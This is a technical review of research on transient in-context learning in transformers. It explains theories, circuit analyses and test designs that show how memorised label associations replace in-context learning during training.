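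Reddy removed the slow stage by using only eight labels and putting all of them in every context. Only two of six networks then learned ICL. So blind copying, which complicates several of the tests, may also help networks learn ICL.

In-context learning didn't fade in Reddy's simulations, although *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* lists his paper among those that observed transience. Reddy contrasts his result with the 2023 runs of Singh and colleagues, in which it did fade, and suggests that their larger networks may slowly memorise the training data.

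### Two solutions that learn at different speeds

Reddy also suggested that a network learns the two solutions independently, at different rates, until no loss remains. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, turned this into a theory that makes numerical predictions. Their task has $K$ random vectors, each with a fixed label of $+1$ or $-1$. The context contains $N$ of these vectors (usually 100) with their labels, and the query is an exact copy of one of them. The network has one attention layer followed by an MLP. It memorised the labels and never learned ICL when $K$ was far below about 10,000, and learned ICL without memorising when $K$ was far above that. Close to the threshold, some runs memorised and others learned ICL, with few in between.

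Their theory describes the network by a formula with two parts:

$$P(+1) = \sigma(z_{\text{mem}} + z_{\text{con}}), \qquad z_{\text{con}} = a \sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{e^{\beta x_j \cdot x_q}}{\sum_k e^{\beta x_k \cdot x_q}}\, \ell_j.$$

Here $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability, and $z_{\text{mem}}$ comes from an MLP that receives only the query $x_q$. The term $z_{\text{con}}$ averages the context labels $\ell_j$, giving more weight to items similar to the query. $\beta$ sets how sharply the network matches context items to the query, and $a$ sets how strongly it copies their labels. The two terms add, as context and memory did in the simplified account of the swapped-label test.

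At the start of training, $\beta$ and $a$ are near zero and the matching item gets only about a hundredth of the attention. Both grow at a rate proportional to $c_1/N$, where $c_1$ is the average probability that memory alone gives to the wrong label. As memory improves, $c_1$ shrinks and ICL develops more slowly. The growth of $\beta$ and $a$ hardly affects memorisation until ICL appears. A network therefore acquires ICL only if it does so before memorising the data.

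The time needed for ICL is proportional to the context length $N$. In separate experiments with MLPs alone, Nguyen and Reddy found that the time needed to memorise $K$ vectors grows roughly as $K^{0.7}$. Setting the two times equal gives a threshold for $K$ proportional to $N^{1/0.7}$, or about $N^{1.43}$, and the exponent they measured in the full network was 1.41. Doubling the context length multiplies the number of vectors needed for ICL by about 2.7. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) also finds that longer contexts delay the attention circuit behind ICL. The MLPs could memorise as many as 50,000 vectors, so the threshold near 10,000 came from the difference in speed and had little to do with limited capacity. Nguyen and Reddy don't rule out that capacity matters in other networks.

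In this theory, ICL can last because learning it leaves so little loss that memorisation nearly stops. ICL fades only if a penalty on large weights is stronger on the attention layer than on the MLP. Memorisation then slowly replaces ICL, and the penalty shrinks the copying strength $a$, which is no longer needed.

The theory also predicts how the scores on two tests should be related. After the network has acquired ICL, and while its loss on new vectors is small,

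$$L_{\text{absent}} \approx -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln L_{\text{novel}}.$$

For example, a loss of 0.01 on new vectors implies a loss of 2.3 on trained vectors that are missing from the context. Assigning both labels equal probability would give a loss of only 0.69. The loss is probably higher because a network with sharp matching and strong copying still copies when nothing matches. It copies the label of the closest item, and so assigns high probability to the wrong label half the time. In runs where ICL faded, the measured losses closely followed the predicted relation.

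This fit supports the assumption that the two parts work independently and that their contributions add, but the task cannot separate CIWL from choosing among all the labels. With two labels and 100 pairs, practically every context contains both labels, so the two are the same.

### A gate between two predictors

*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* also assumes two predictors, but has a gate choose between them. The in-weight predictor $g$ is a table with one row for each possible query $x$. The row gives a probability for every label and ignores the context. The in-context predictor $h$ receives the whole sequence $\tilde{x}$ and averages the labels in the context, giving more weight to items that resemble the query. It also reserves a small probability $\epsilon$ for every label, so that its loss can't become infinite. The output is

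$$f(\tilde{x}) = \alpha(\tilde{x})\, g(x) + (1-\alpha(\tilde{x}))\, h(\tilde{x}),$$

where the gate $\alpha(\tilde{x})$ lies between 0 and 1.

Which predictor does better depends on the amount of data and the quality of the context. If the query $x$ has occurred $N_x$ times in training and there are $C$ labels, the best possible table exceeds the lowest achievable loss by about

$$\frac{C-1}{2}\cdot\frac{\ln N_x}{N_x},$$

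which shrinks towards zero as $N_x$ grows. More data doesn't help $h$ in the same way, because its attention always gives some weight to items with the wrong label, and the paper limits how sharply it can match. If the right label is missing from the context, its loss is $\ln(1/\epsilon)$.

With ten labels, eight context pairs and $\epsilon = 0.001$, as in the paper's illustration, $h$ can't get its loss below about 0.13 when four of the pairs have the wrong label. By the formula above, a table achieves a lower loss than $h$ after roughly 200 occurrences of the query, if the labels are almost free of noise. A common class occurs that often early in training and a rare one much later, so for a while the best policy is to recall the labels of common classes and read those of rare classes from the context.

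The ideal gate is 1 when $g$ has the lower expected loss and 0 otherwise. Expected loss isn't available during training, but each new sequence provides a sample of the loss. The paper analyses a procedure that updates $g$ and $h$ after every sequence, each according to its own loss, and moves the gate towards whichever has the lower total loss so far. Under this procedure, the average loss approaches that of the best choice in hindsight.

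In the gated model, $h$ keeps learning even when the gate never selects it, so if ICL fades, it may still be intact but unused. In Nguyen and Reddy's theory, good memorization slows the learning of ICL, and if ICL fades, the copying itself has become weaker.

The gated model also doesn't determine which predictor it would use on swapped-label test sequences without a further assumption about how the gate generalises. The gate has a separate value for every sequence, and training can set it only for sequences that occur in training, which swapped-label sequences don't.

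### Comparing a transformer with each predictor

A real transformer has no separate $g$ and $h$ to inspect, so the paper trains two more transformers as stand-ins. One is trained only on sequences whose context lacks the query's class, so it has to memorise. The other is trained only on sequences whose context contains the class. Their error rates show how well each strategy can do on the given data, and the paper compares them with the error of an ordinary transformer, for which 90 percent of the contexts contain the query's class.

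The main version has ten classes of noisy random vectors and a context of one pair. Five common classes supply 90 percent of the queries, and five rare classes supply the rest. In a test that resembles swapped labels, each class takes the label of the next class in its group (common or rare), and the last class takes the label of the first. The paper measures error with the usual and the shifted labels, with relevant and irrelevant contexts, and separately for common and rare classes.

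With small datasets, the ordinary transformer followed the shifted labels. With larger ones, the memorising stand-in caught up with the context-using one, and the ordinary transformer stopped following the context. This happened at smaller dataset sizes for common classes, so at some sizes the transformer showed both ICL and IWL. Doubling the noise, which makes memorisation harder, preserved ICL at every dataset size. These results agree with the theory, but the horizontal axis is dataset size, and every network gets 50,000 updates. A falling curve therefore means that networks trained on more data ended up using the context less, not that a single network lost the ability during training.

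With only one pair in the context, blind copying and CIWL can both solve most of the training sequences and pass the shifted-label test. Longer contexts prevent this if some of the pairs are irrelevant. In a version with four pairs, the transformer did not learn ICL when too few of them were relevant.

The Omniglot version uses two pairs, with 20 common classes and the other 1,603 as rare ones. Every character occurs in training, which leaves none for a novel-class test, so the evidence for ICL again comes from shifted labels. The transformer used the context for rare classes when the dataset was small but not when it was large. If common classes supply 90 percent of the queries, a dataset of 10,000 sequences has on average less than one query per rare class, and a dataset of a million has about 62. Memorising the rare classes is impossible in the first case and feasible in the second, so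 the change fits the theory. The change occurred without added noise, unlike in the experiments with vectors.

The paper states that its theory explains the transience of in-context learning (ICL) only where in-weights learning eventually performs better. It leaves open why ICL fades in tasks like that of Singh and colleagues, where both could in principle perform equally well.

The same paper extends the conflict between memory and context to Gemini Nano 1, a language model with 1.8 billion parameters. The model was fine-tuned on eight questions about where certain people live, so that the memorised answers were known. Before fine-tuning, when a prompt stated that Kaitlyn lives in the invented city Kjheergg, the model always answered "Kjheergg". Afterwards it sometimes gave the memorised city instead, and even when it followed the prompt, it assigned the memorised city a higher probability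 than before.

### A hybrid that looks like a mixture

The model can't produce CIWL with the ideal gate, which is always 0 or 1. With a gate in between, it can imitate CIWL, much like the earlier hypothetical network whose copying outweighed its memory. Suppose the gate is 0.2 and $h$, finding no match, splits its weight evenly between two context labels. If $g$ assigns probability 1 to a label that is missing from the context, that label gets 0.2 and loses to the context labels, which get 0.4 each. If the label is in the context, it gets 0.6 and beats the other context label, which gets 0.4.

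Someone who fitted the gated model to these two results would conclude that the network mixes ICL and IWL, even if it used stored associations to pick a label from the context. To represent CIWL directly, the model needs a third predictor that takes the table's probabilities for the labels in the context and rescales them. A network trained on sequences that contain the right label beside an unrelated item could stand in for this predictor. It might still learn ordinary IWL, but its error would show how much having the right label in the context improves predictions from stored associations.

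### Reading the solutions from the weights

If researchers know which arrangement of weights produces each solution, they can look for both directly. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* does this for a task of completing token pairs, in which common tokens have a usual partner and rare ones don't. Under the paper's assumptions, the relevant weights of a two-layer transformer are a combination of only 28 known patterns. Training concentrated on four of these. Three of them together perform ICL by attending to the previous token, matching the query to an earlier token, and outputting the retrieved token. The fourth performs IWL by mapping a common token straight to its usual partner. When the researchers confined training to these four patterns, the network developed in much the same way as an unrestricted one.

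The strength of each pattern gives a second record of training, to set beside the scores on the paper's rare-token and common-token probes. Here memory came first, because a single pattern is enough to answer every query about a common token followed by its usual partner. Once it is in place, the training signal for ICL shrinks by the factor

$$f_r + (1-f_r)f_v,$$

where $f_r$ is the share of rare tokens and $f_v$ is the share of common-token queries with an unusual partner. If both are 0.1, only 19 percent of the signal remains. Repeating the relevant pair $b$ times in a long context multiplies the signal by about $b$. ICL arrives late in this task but has queries that only it can answer, unlike in fully bursty training on Omniglot.

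The 28 patterns also include one for CIWL, though the paper doesn't discuss it in those terms. In that pattern, the second layer attends from the query to its usual partner wherever the partner occurs in the context, and the network can then copy it. The trained network made little use of this pattern, perhaps because a direct map from each common token to its partner was easy to learn. This clarity depends on strong assumptions: the token vectors are orthogonal, the part of attention that writes information is fixed, and the main analysis leaves out MLPs. The paper proves that a network that starts as a combination of the 28 patterns remains one, but it has only experimental evidence that other networks move towards them.

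Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, compared weights with a known algorithm before and after ICL faded. In their task, five random points on a sphere define five classes, and every other point belongs to the class of the nearest of the five. The network sees labelled points but not the five that define the classes. Dragutinović and colleagues proved that one attention layer can take a single gradient descent step using the context as training data. The resulting formula has the same form as $z_{\text{con}}$ above, with one number for the sharpness of matching and one for the strength of copying. When every context had new classes, trained networks gave nearly the same predictions as this formula and responded similarly to small changes in the query.

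To make memorisation possible, they added an MLP and used only $m$ fixed sets of class points throughout training. With 2 sets, the network memorised at once. With 4, 8 or 16, accuracy on new sets rose and then fell, and with 512 or more, ICL lasted longer. For $m = 16$, they plotted the weights at peak accuracy and at the end of training. The weights resembled those of the known algorithm, with some noise, at the peak but not at the end. This supports the behavioural result, but the comparison was by eye, and the final weights are hard to interpret because the MLP may transform the attention output.

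A network can also depart from one formula and still use the context. Some of their networks, trained with nothing to memorise, solved the task by attending to the most distant points and ruling out those points' labels. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) studies a broader task that includes Reddy's as a special case. Matching and copying emerge in a single phase in Reddy's task, while the broader task produces several phases with different circuits.

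The final strategy, which Dragutinović and colleagues call in-weights learning, still depends on the context for every answer, so it can't be in-weights learning in the narrow sense of recalling a label from the query alone. The same point may belong to class 2 under one of the 16 sets and class 5 under another, and the network can tell which set applies only from the context. If it still does well on the trained sets, it must be using the labelled points to recognise the set, then applying boundaries stored in its weights. Its falling accuracy on new sets shows that it has lost a general way of learning from context.

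## Interventions inside the network

Dragutinović and colleagues could compare a network's weights with a known algorithm because they had designed the task around one. Researchers can't do this with networks trained on Omniglot, but they can look at which items a network attends to, change one part of the network and see how its answers change. If the behavioural tests have identified the right strategy, a circuit in the network should carry it out, and changing that circuit should change the test scores in predictable ways.

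### Two circuits that copy a label

Each attention layer contains several *attention heads*, which work in parallel. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe a head as something that moves information from one position in the sequence to another. For the query at position $q$, a head computes

$$h_q = \sum_{j \le q} A_{qj}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad A_{qj} = \frac{e^{x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}}{\sum_{k \le q} e^{x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k}},$$

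where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$. The matrix $W_{QK}$ determines how the head divides its attention $A_{qj}$ among the positions, and $W_{OV}$ determines what it passes on from them. Since these are separate steps, researchers can overwrite the attention and leave the rest of the head alone. The network adds each head's output to the vector already at that position and reads its answer from the final sum. That sum still includes the query's original vector, so a drawing can also affect the answer directly, without going through any head.

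The *induction circuit* performs ICL with two heads in different layers. In the sequence X 23, Y 24, X, the final X is the query. A *previous-token head* in the first layer attends from each label to the drawing just before it and copies information about that drawing to the label's position. An *induction head* in the second layer matches the query to the information at the position of 23, which follows a drawing of X, and copies 23 to the output. The circuit works for any character and any label. It needs two layers because the induction head uses the information that the previous-token head copied.

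Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads also account for most in-context learning in large language models. They rated their evidence as causal for small networks but mainly correlational for large ones.

The other circuit is a *skip-trigram copier*. A skip-trigram is a pattern of three items in which the first can be far from the other two. In an example from Elhage and colleagues, a head at the word "in" attends back to an earlier "keep" and makes "mind" more likely. In the labelling task, the weights associate the drawing X with the label 23, so the head attends from X directly to 23, wherever it is in the context and whichever drawing is next to it, and then copies the label. This one-layer circuit is one way to carry out CIWL, the hybrid that uses memory to choose among the labels in the context.

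On a training sequence, both circuits attend from X to 23, so the attention pattern is as ambiguous as the answer. Researchers therefore have to measure attention on the same specially built sequences they use for the behavioural tests.

### Attention on label-available and swapped-label sequences

Singh and colleagues (2025) did this for their two-layer network, which has eight heads per layer and no MLPs. Label-available sequences contain no drawing that an induction circuit could match to the query. On these sequences, at the end of training, every second-layer head still gave most of the query's attention to the right label, about 0.8 on average, no matter which drawing the label was paired with.

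On swapped-label sequences, the heads' attention to the context's label minus their attention to the memorised one rose early in training, when the network was following the context, and later turned negative. Accuracy on the swapped-label test had moved in the same direction, so the shift towards memory appears in the heads' attention as well as in the final answers.

A head can attend to a label without affecting the answer, so the researchers also tested what the attention does. They left one second-layer head active at a time and *clamped* its attention, replacing the computed values with ones that gave a chosen share to the right label and the rest to the wrong one. Over 5,000 label-available sequences, accuracy followed the chosen share almost perfectly for every head, which shows that each head copies whichever label it attends to. The first-layer heads contribute almost nothing directly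 to the output. When the researchers cut only that connection, accuracy on the label-available test fell from 98.7 to 98.5 percent.

Two heads with the same average attention often attended quite differently on single sequences. Sharpening one head's attention improved its accuracy when it worked alone, but often made the whole network worse when the other heads were active. Singh and colleagues suspect, on evidence they call preliminary, that each of the associations for the 12,800 classes is stored across several of the eight heads.

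### The same second layer for both strategies

Although one layer can do CIWL, the two-layer network had come to depend on both. To find out how, Singh and colleagues (2025) removed the first layer's influence on the second layer's keys, values and queries, one at a time. Accuracy on the label-available test, where guessing would give 50 percent, dropped to 57.5 percent without the influence on the keys, which the head compares with the query, and to 59.3 percent without the influence on the values, which the head copies. Without the influence on the query, accuracy was still 95.4 percent. So the second layer depends on what the first layer writes at the context positions, but very little on what it writes at the query.

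An induction circuit depends on its first layer in a similar way, which suggested that ICL and CIWL might share parts. Singh and colleagues tested this by replacing the second layer and output weights of each saved checkpoint with those from the end of the same training run. Except during the flat period at the very start, the combined networks reproduced the original scores at every point, including the rise and fall of ICL. The second layer of a network that no longer did ICL could therefore still do it when it received input from an earlier first layer.

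The reverse experiment kept the first layer and the input embeddings fixed at one checkpoint and took the second layer from later ones. The scores stayed roughly where they had been at the fixed checkpoint, so if ICL was dominant there, it remained dominant.

While ICL is strong, some first-layer heads attend from each label to the drawing before it, as previous-token heads do. Later, the label positions attend mainly to themselves. Singh and colleagues believe that the first layer then turns each label into something like a typical drawing of its character, which the second layer can compare with the query as before. For the swapped sequence X 24, Y 23, X, this would work as follows.

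| First-layer heads attend to | Information at 24 | Information at 23 | Position that matches the query | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The previous drawing | X, from the context | Y, from the context | 24 | 24 |
| The label itself | Y, from memory | X, from memory | 23 | 23 |

The same account explains the other scores. On the neutral-label test, the labels 0 and 1 would bring up the characters they labeled in training. Neither character resembles X, so the second layer favors neither label and the network's choice is random. On the label-available test, 23 brings up X regardless of the drawing beside it.

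Singh and colleagues say the part about typical drawings is hard to verify directly because the associations seem to be spread over several heads. The evidence that the second layer is shared is much stronger. Combining a first layer from the middle of training with a second layer from the end could easily have produced nonsense, since the two had never been used together. The combination produced the expected answers, which is hard to explain unless the second layer does nearly the same computation throughout.

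Finding an induction head doesn't show that a network performs ICL. The second-layer heads still attend to the right label on training sequences after ICL has faded, so identifying the strategy they serve requires knowing what input they get from the first layer. Olsson and colleagues avoid part of this problem by defining induction heads through their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where stored associations are of little use. By that definition, a second-layer head might no longer count as an induction head late in training, even though the function of its weights has barely changed.

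### How much pure in-weights learning is left

Despite its low score on the absent-class test, the network may still have a memory of 23 that works without the context but is outweighed by copying. If so, the drawing of X alone should be able to raise the score of 23, most simply through the direct pathway from the query's vector to the output.

This pathway alone produces the 62.46 percent accuracy that Singh and colleagues (2025) measured on the label-available test with every attention head switched off. A network that answered correctly on a quarter of the trials and at random on the rest would score about the same.

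For the opposite test, they ran the network twice on each sequence. In the first run they saved the heads' attention and the values that the heads copied. In the second they set the embeddings to zero but gave the heads the saved attention and values, which disabled only the direct pathway. Accuracy dropped only from 98.74 to 96.72 percent. The direct pathway is evidently mostly redundant, because the heads produce the right answer without it on most of the sequences it can solve.

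This counts against a hidden memory of that kind, since what the direct pathway stores is too weak to explain the high score on the label-available test. The two ablations miss one possible source of recall, because a head could also recall a label by attending to the query itself. That contribution would remain in the second ablation and vanish in the first. It is probably small, because about 0.8 of the attention already goes to the right label, but neither figure excludes it.

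A drop in accuracy after an ablation is hard to interpret, because removing a head gives the later parts of the network inputs they never received in training. Those parts may fail because the input is unfamiliar, even if they didn't need the head's information. The drops to 57.5 and 59.3 percent could partly reflect this. The layer-combining experiments are less affected by this problem, because they produced correct and predictable behaviour.

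The absence of a drop in accuracy can also mislead. In the 2024 experiment with 50 characters and changing labels, Singh and colleagues removed one second-layer head at a time. Only removing the strongest head made a visible difference, and it lowered accuracy by just one percentage point. When they kept the strongest head and removed all the others, accuracy was still about 98 percent. Several of the weaker heads also did well alone, so the heads could back one another up. Singh and colleagues warn that removing parts one at a time can lead researchers to dismiss a part that does perform the function they are studying.

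### Training on data that only one strategy can solve

If a network scores zero on a test of some strategy, it may be unable to learn that strategy, or its training may not have required it. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by training the same kind of network on sequences where only that strategy works. Singh and colleagues (2023) did this for both strategies, training some networks that had to memorise and others entirely on neutral-label sequences, which require in-context learning.

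Singh and colleagues asked why wider networks, which use longer vectors at each position, kept ICL for longer in ordinary bursty training. Wider networks showed no consistent advantage when only ICL could solve the task, which suggests that width doesn't simply improve ICL. They did memorise better when the task could only be solved from memory. The researchers concluded that ICL and memorisation compete for room in the network's vectors, and that extra width reduces the competition. This inference is reasonable, because wider networks should have dropped ICL sooner if better memory were all that mattered. But the memory-only control trained pure IWL, and networks trained on bursty data may end up with CIWL instead, which could need much less room.

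The 2025 experiments used separate training data for CIWL, built like the label-available test, and *ICL-only* data, in which each character's label changes from one sequence to the next. On the ICL-only data, the two-layer network learned to pick one of the two labels in the context and then made very slow progress. The same kind of network learned ICL quickly on bursty data, where it could also have used memory.

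A network can get stuck even when it is able to represent ICL. Singh and colleagues (2025) repeated the ICL-only training with the second layer and output weights fixed at their values from the end of an ordinary bursty run, after CIWL had taken over. Only the first layer and the embeddings could change, and the network learned ICL rapidly. It had been missing a usable second layer, which could be taken from the CIWL-dominated network.

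In the 2024 study, Singh and colleagues split the induction circuit into three components by supplying perfect versions of some parts throughout training. The components were copying the previous drawing forward, matching the query to it, and copying the label to the output. The network learned each one smoothly when the other two were already in place, but when it had to learn all three together, the loss stayed flat for a long time and then fell suddenly. The study's explanation for this long plateau is that no component is much use before the others exist. More classes slowed the matching component and more labels slowed label copying, which may be why a task with 12,800 classes was so much harder than one with 50 characters and five labels.

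The result with late weights might depend on something the second layer kept from the bursty run's earlier phase of ICL. To test this, Singh and colleagues took second layers from a network trained only on CIWL data, whose training had never required ICL. Layers taken between 9.8 million and 31.5 million sequences into training still made ICL learnable. Earlier ones didn't, presumably because they weren't developed enough, and neither did later ones, which Singh and colleagues think had become too specialised. So learning CIWL produces a second layer that ICL can use, but without bursty data the layer stays usable only for a while.

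They then took checkpoints from the CIWL-only run and continued training them on bursty data. ICL appeared and faded as usual when training resumed from early checkpoints, but it never appeared from late ones, even though bursty data normally produces it. The architecture and the new training data were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how far CIWL had already developed.

In another control, the researchers prevented first-layer heads from attending to the previous token during training. ICL never emerged, but CIWL developed almost as before, so CIWL doesn't need an earlier phase of ICL. They also identified three first-layer heads whose removal from checkpoints near the peak of ICL reduced accuracy on the neutral-label test to chance. When they trained the network again from the same starting weights with those heads switched off, ICL still emerged, slightly later,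 using other heads. It is therefore unlikely that ICL appears only because a few heads happen to start out close to a solution. The effect of an ablation also depends on its timing, because a network trained without the heads from the start can compensate for their absence.

### A small model of sharing and competition

Singh and colleagues (2025) summarise these interactions in a model with four vectors, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, which gradient descent adjusts towards the target values $a^*$, $b^*$, $c^*$ and $d^*$. The loss is

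$$\left(\lVert a^* \otimes b^* \otimes c^* - a \otimes b \otimes c\rVert^2 + \mu\right)\, \lVert d^* \otimes b^* \otimes c^* - d \otimes b \otimes c\rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert a \otimes d\rVert^2.$$

Here $\otimes$ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the next, so a strategy works only if all three of its vectors are right. ICL consists of $a$, $b$ and $c$, and CIWL of $d$, $b$ and $c$. The shared vectors $b$ and $c$ represent the second layer, while $a$ and $d$ represent the two possible uses of the first layer. The last term penalises using the first layer in both ways at once. A positive $\mu$ means perfect ICL still leaves some loss unless CIWL is also in place.

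In the simulations, $d$ has 160 entries and the other vectors have 20 each, so CIWL takes longer to learn. ICL develops first and brings $b$ and $c$ close to their targets. After $d$ catches up, $a$ shrinks back to zero. With $\mu = 0$, ICL dominates and persists.

Singh and colleagues built the model to reproduce the rise and fall of ICL they had already seen, so that match isn't independent evidence. Two other results are more informative. In the simulation, CIWL briefly gets worse when ICL is nearly complete, and they found a similar worsening when they rechecked the real network's loss on label-available sequences. The model also implied that ICL would last if it could eventually perform as well as CIWL, which led to their successful experiment with identical drawings in context and query.

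### Networks with more layers and MLPs

Most of these results come from a network far simpler than the 12-layer ones in which Singh and colleagues (2023) first saw ICL fade. The 12-layer networks have MLPs and train their own image encoder. The closest thing to an intervention on them is selective *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights that Singh and colleagues applied to one type of layer at a time. The penalty reduced the decline of ICL when applied to the MLPs or the image encoder, but not when applied to the attention layers.

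They connect this with earlier work that locates stored facts in MLPs, and take it as a further sign that ICL fades because it competes with memorised labels. This fits Nguyen and Reddy's theory, in which the outcome depends on whether the penalty falls more heavily on the attention layer or on the MLP. But the two-layer network of 2025 has a frozen encoder and no MLPs, and it still replaced ICL with a memory-based strategy. ICL can therefore fade without MLPs, although a larger network may store most of its labels in them.

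Weight decay is also a rather indirect way to locate memory. It changes which solution the network learns during training, so it can't show where a network trained without it stores labels. Switching off the MLPs in a trained 12-layer network and repeating the label-available test would be more direct, although a low score would again be harder to interpret because later layers would receive inputs unlike those in training.

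When Singh and colleagues (2025) added MLPs to their two-layer network, the test scores in the main setting followed a similar course. With five drawings per class instead of 20, however, ICL faded and then came back. Because they found it hard to predict which strategy such a network would converge to, they used attention-only networks for the detailed analysis. In those networks, ICL emerged only with learned position vectors and not with two standard position encodings, probably because the standard encodings made previous-token heads harder to learn. Larger networks don't have this restriction. The 2025 paper reports the accuracy of 12-layer networks on swapped labels but doesn't trace their circuits, so it's unclear whether their early layers also switch from the previous drawing to the label itself.

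In some networks, this switch can't be why ICL fades. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) finds the same rise and fall in several tasks, including one studied with a one-layer transformer, where induction heads never form. The paper argues that explanations based on a specific circuit can't account for transience in such settings.

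## How the choice of test changes the claim that in-context learning disappears

Researchers judge whether a network has lost in-context learning (ICL) by its test scores, so the answer depends on which test they ran and when they stopped training. The mechanism behind the loss may differ from one network to another.

### Training for a hundred times longer

Chan and colleagues stopped training at 500,000 steps. By then, their networks trained on the highest share of bursty sequences showed no sign of losing ICL, although some trained on fewer bursty sequences did. Singh and colleagues (2023) repeated the all-bursty setting, again scored few-shot sequences on the labels 0 and 1, and trained for 50 million steps. ICL peaked after the point where the earlier runs had ended, then went through a long decline.

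Both papers used the same scoring, so the decline appeared because training ran longer. No fixed number of steps is guaranteed to be long enough to show it, because the timing depends on the data. In the 2023 experiments, ICL peaked higher and declined more slowly when there were more classes. Going from 10 to 20 drawings per class also raised the peak but made the decline steeper. Singh and colleagues also compared two datasets with 256,000 drawing-label pairs each. ICL peaked higher and declined more slowly with 12,800 classes of 20 drawings than with 1,600 classes of 160 drawings, perhaps because each class came up less often. Network depth had little effect on the rate of decline.

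They also replaced the drawings with token vectors from LLaMA, a family of language models, after grouping similar tokens into classes. On all eight datasets built this way, in-context learning faded whenever it emerged. In the main version, with 3,200 classes of five tokens, it peaked lower and faded sooner than with drawings. With one random initialisation, in-context learning never emerged.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* found that the variety of training tasks has a similar effect. Networks trained on few different tasks memorised them immediately. With a moderate number of tasks, performance on new tasks rose and then fell, and with many it often stayed high throughout training. In that last case, performance might have stayed high permanently, or it might have fallen with more training. The paper's classification runs lasted 100,000 steps, a fifth of the 500,000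 that proved too short in 2022.

### Two tests over the same period

The choice of test can change whether in-context learning appears to disappear, even when the network and the run length stay the same. In the 2023 appendix runs with 12,800 classes, accuracy on swapped labels rose and then clearly fell, while accuracy on neutral labels did not decline. Singh and colleagues attribute the lack of decline on neutral labels to the short run, since in-context learning did decline in their longer experiments with 12,800 classes.

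The swapped-label score would fall first even if nothing happened to ICL. Let $c$ again be the strength with which the context favours its label, and $w$ the strength with which memory favours the usual one. If the two simply add up, then

$$A_{\text{neutral}} = P(c > 0), \qquad A_{\text{swapped}} = P(c > w).$$

Memory of X favours 23, so $w$ is not negative, and the second accuracy can't exceed the first. The table below shows a hypothetical network in which $c$ is normally distributed across sequences with a standard deviation of 1.

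| Average $c$ | $w$ | Neutral-label accuracy | Swapped-label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 2 | 99.9% | 84% |
| 3 | 4 | 99.9% | 16% |
| 1 | 4 | 84% | 0.1% |
| 0 | 4 | 50% | below 0.1% |

In the first three rows, the network's use of context doesn't change. A researcher who had only the swapped-label scores would report that ICL had collapsed, while one who had only the neutral-label scores would report no change. The 2023 appendix runs could have ended in any of these rows. An early drop in swapped-label scores may signal that ICL will fade later, but a network could also stay in the state shown in the third row indefinitely, with strong memory and an intact ability to use context.

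### From 3 million to 20 million sequences

Singh and colleagues (2025) ran several tests on their two-layer network throughout the rise and fall of ICL, measuring training in sequences instead of steps. All the scores stayed at chance until the circuits in the second layer formed. Soon afterwards, accuracy on swapped labels peaked, and at that point ICL determined the network's answers. From about 3 million sequences onward, the network also scored above chance on the label-available test.

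Both in-context and in-weights learning were present until about 20 million sequences. During that time, accuracy on swapped labels fell below 0.5 and continued towards 0. Accuracy on neutral labels was still above chance after swapped-label accuracy had dropped below 0.5. It declined later, while accuracy on the label-available test approached 1.

So ICL stopped being dominant before it disappeared. The formula above suggests this order, but it doesn't imply that ICL had to disappear. The fall in the neutral-label score is the evidence that this network lost some of its ICL ability and didn't just acquire a stronger memory.

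Different starting weights shifted the times but left the general shape of the curves unchanged. The order of the training data made almost no difference. The times aren't comparable across architectures, though. This small network went through the entire cycle in 20 million sequences, or about 625,000 steps of 32 sequences each, which is only slightly longer than the 2022 runs. The 12-layer network in the 2023 paper hadn't reached its peak after 500,000 steps of the same size. It had to learn its own image encoder and read eight context pairs, whereas the smaller network had a frozen encoder and two pairs.

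### What takes the place of ICL

In 2023, Singh and colleagues wrote that in-weights learning (IWL) replaces in-context learning (ICL). Their main evidence was accuracy on the absent-class test, which rose very slowly while ICL declined. In 2025, their new network passed the label-available test but failed the absent-class test, so they called the strategy that replaced ICL "context-constrained in-weights learning" (CIWL).

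The new name, CIWL, doesn't necessarily apply to the old networks. Their absent-class scores rose, which suggests some pure IWL, and the label-available test appeared only in the appendix, on networks with a frozen encoder. The 12-layer networks may well have ended up with a mixture of the two, or developed CIWL first and some pure IWL later. The main runs had no label-available score, so "IWL" was a reasonable name for the memory the absent-class test could detect, though that may have been only a small part of the total.

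The distinction affects what the network can do after it loses ICL. A network with IWL can label a character that doesn't appear in the context. A network with only CIWL can't do this or follow new labels given in the context, so it does well only on sequences like those in training.

CIWL also complicates the 2023 conjecture that memory wins in the long run because attention is imprecise, since CIWL itself needs attention to find the right label in the context. In 2025, Singh and colleagues pointed to a narrower difference. ICL must match the query to another drawing of the same character, which varies from sequence to sequence, while CIWL matches it to a label that is always the same, which should be easier to perfect.

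### Four meanings of "disappeared"

A paper that reports that ICL has disappeared may be making any of four claims, each of which needs different evidence. The last column of the table applies to the two-layer network of 2025.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Two-layer network, late in training |
|---|---|---|
| ICL no longer wins conflicts with memory | Swapped-label accuracy below 0.5 | True |
| ICL fails even when memory favours neither answer | Neutral-label or novel-class accuracy at chance, with two-label scoring | True, after roughly 20 million sequences |
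| The ICL circuit is gone | Interventions on the network's parts | True of the first layer, false of the second |
| The network can't quickly relearn ICL | Further training on data that require ICL | Probably false |

The first two claims are about behaviour, so test sequences can settle them. The third requires evidence from inside the network. Replacing the first layer from late in training with a version from earlier in training restored in-context learning. The second half of the circuit therefore still worked, and the failure on neutral labels came from a broken connection in the circuit.

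The evidence for the fourth claim is less direct. A fresh first layer learned ICL rapidly when attached to the late second layer. This suggests that the complete network could also relearn ICL quickly, but its first layer already performs a different function and might change more slowly than an untrained one. A direct test would continue training the final network on reshuffled labels and compare its progress with that of a new network. Fully formed CIWL networks failed to acquire ICL from bursty sequences, which is weak evidence for the fourth claim because a network that already solves those sequences gets little training signal to learn ICL.

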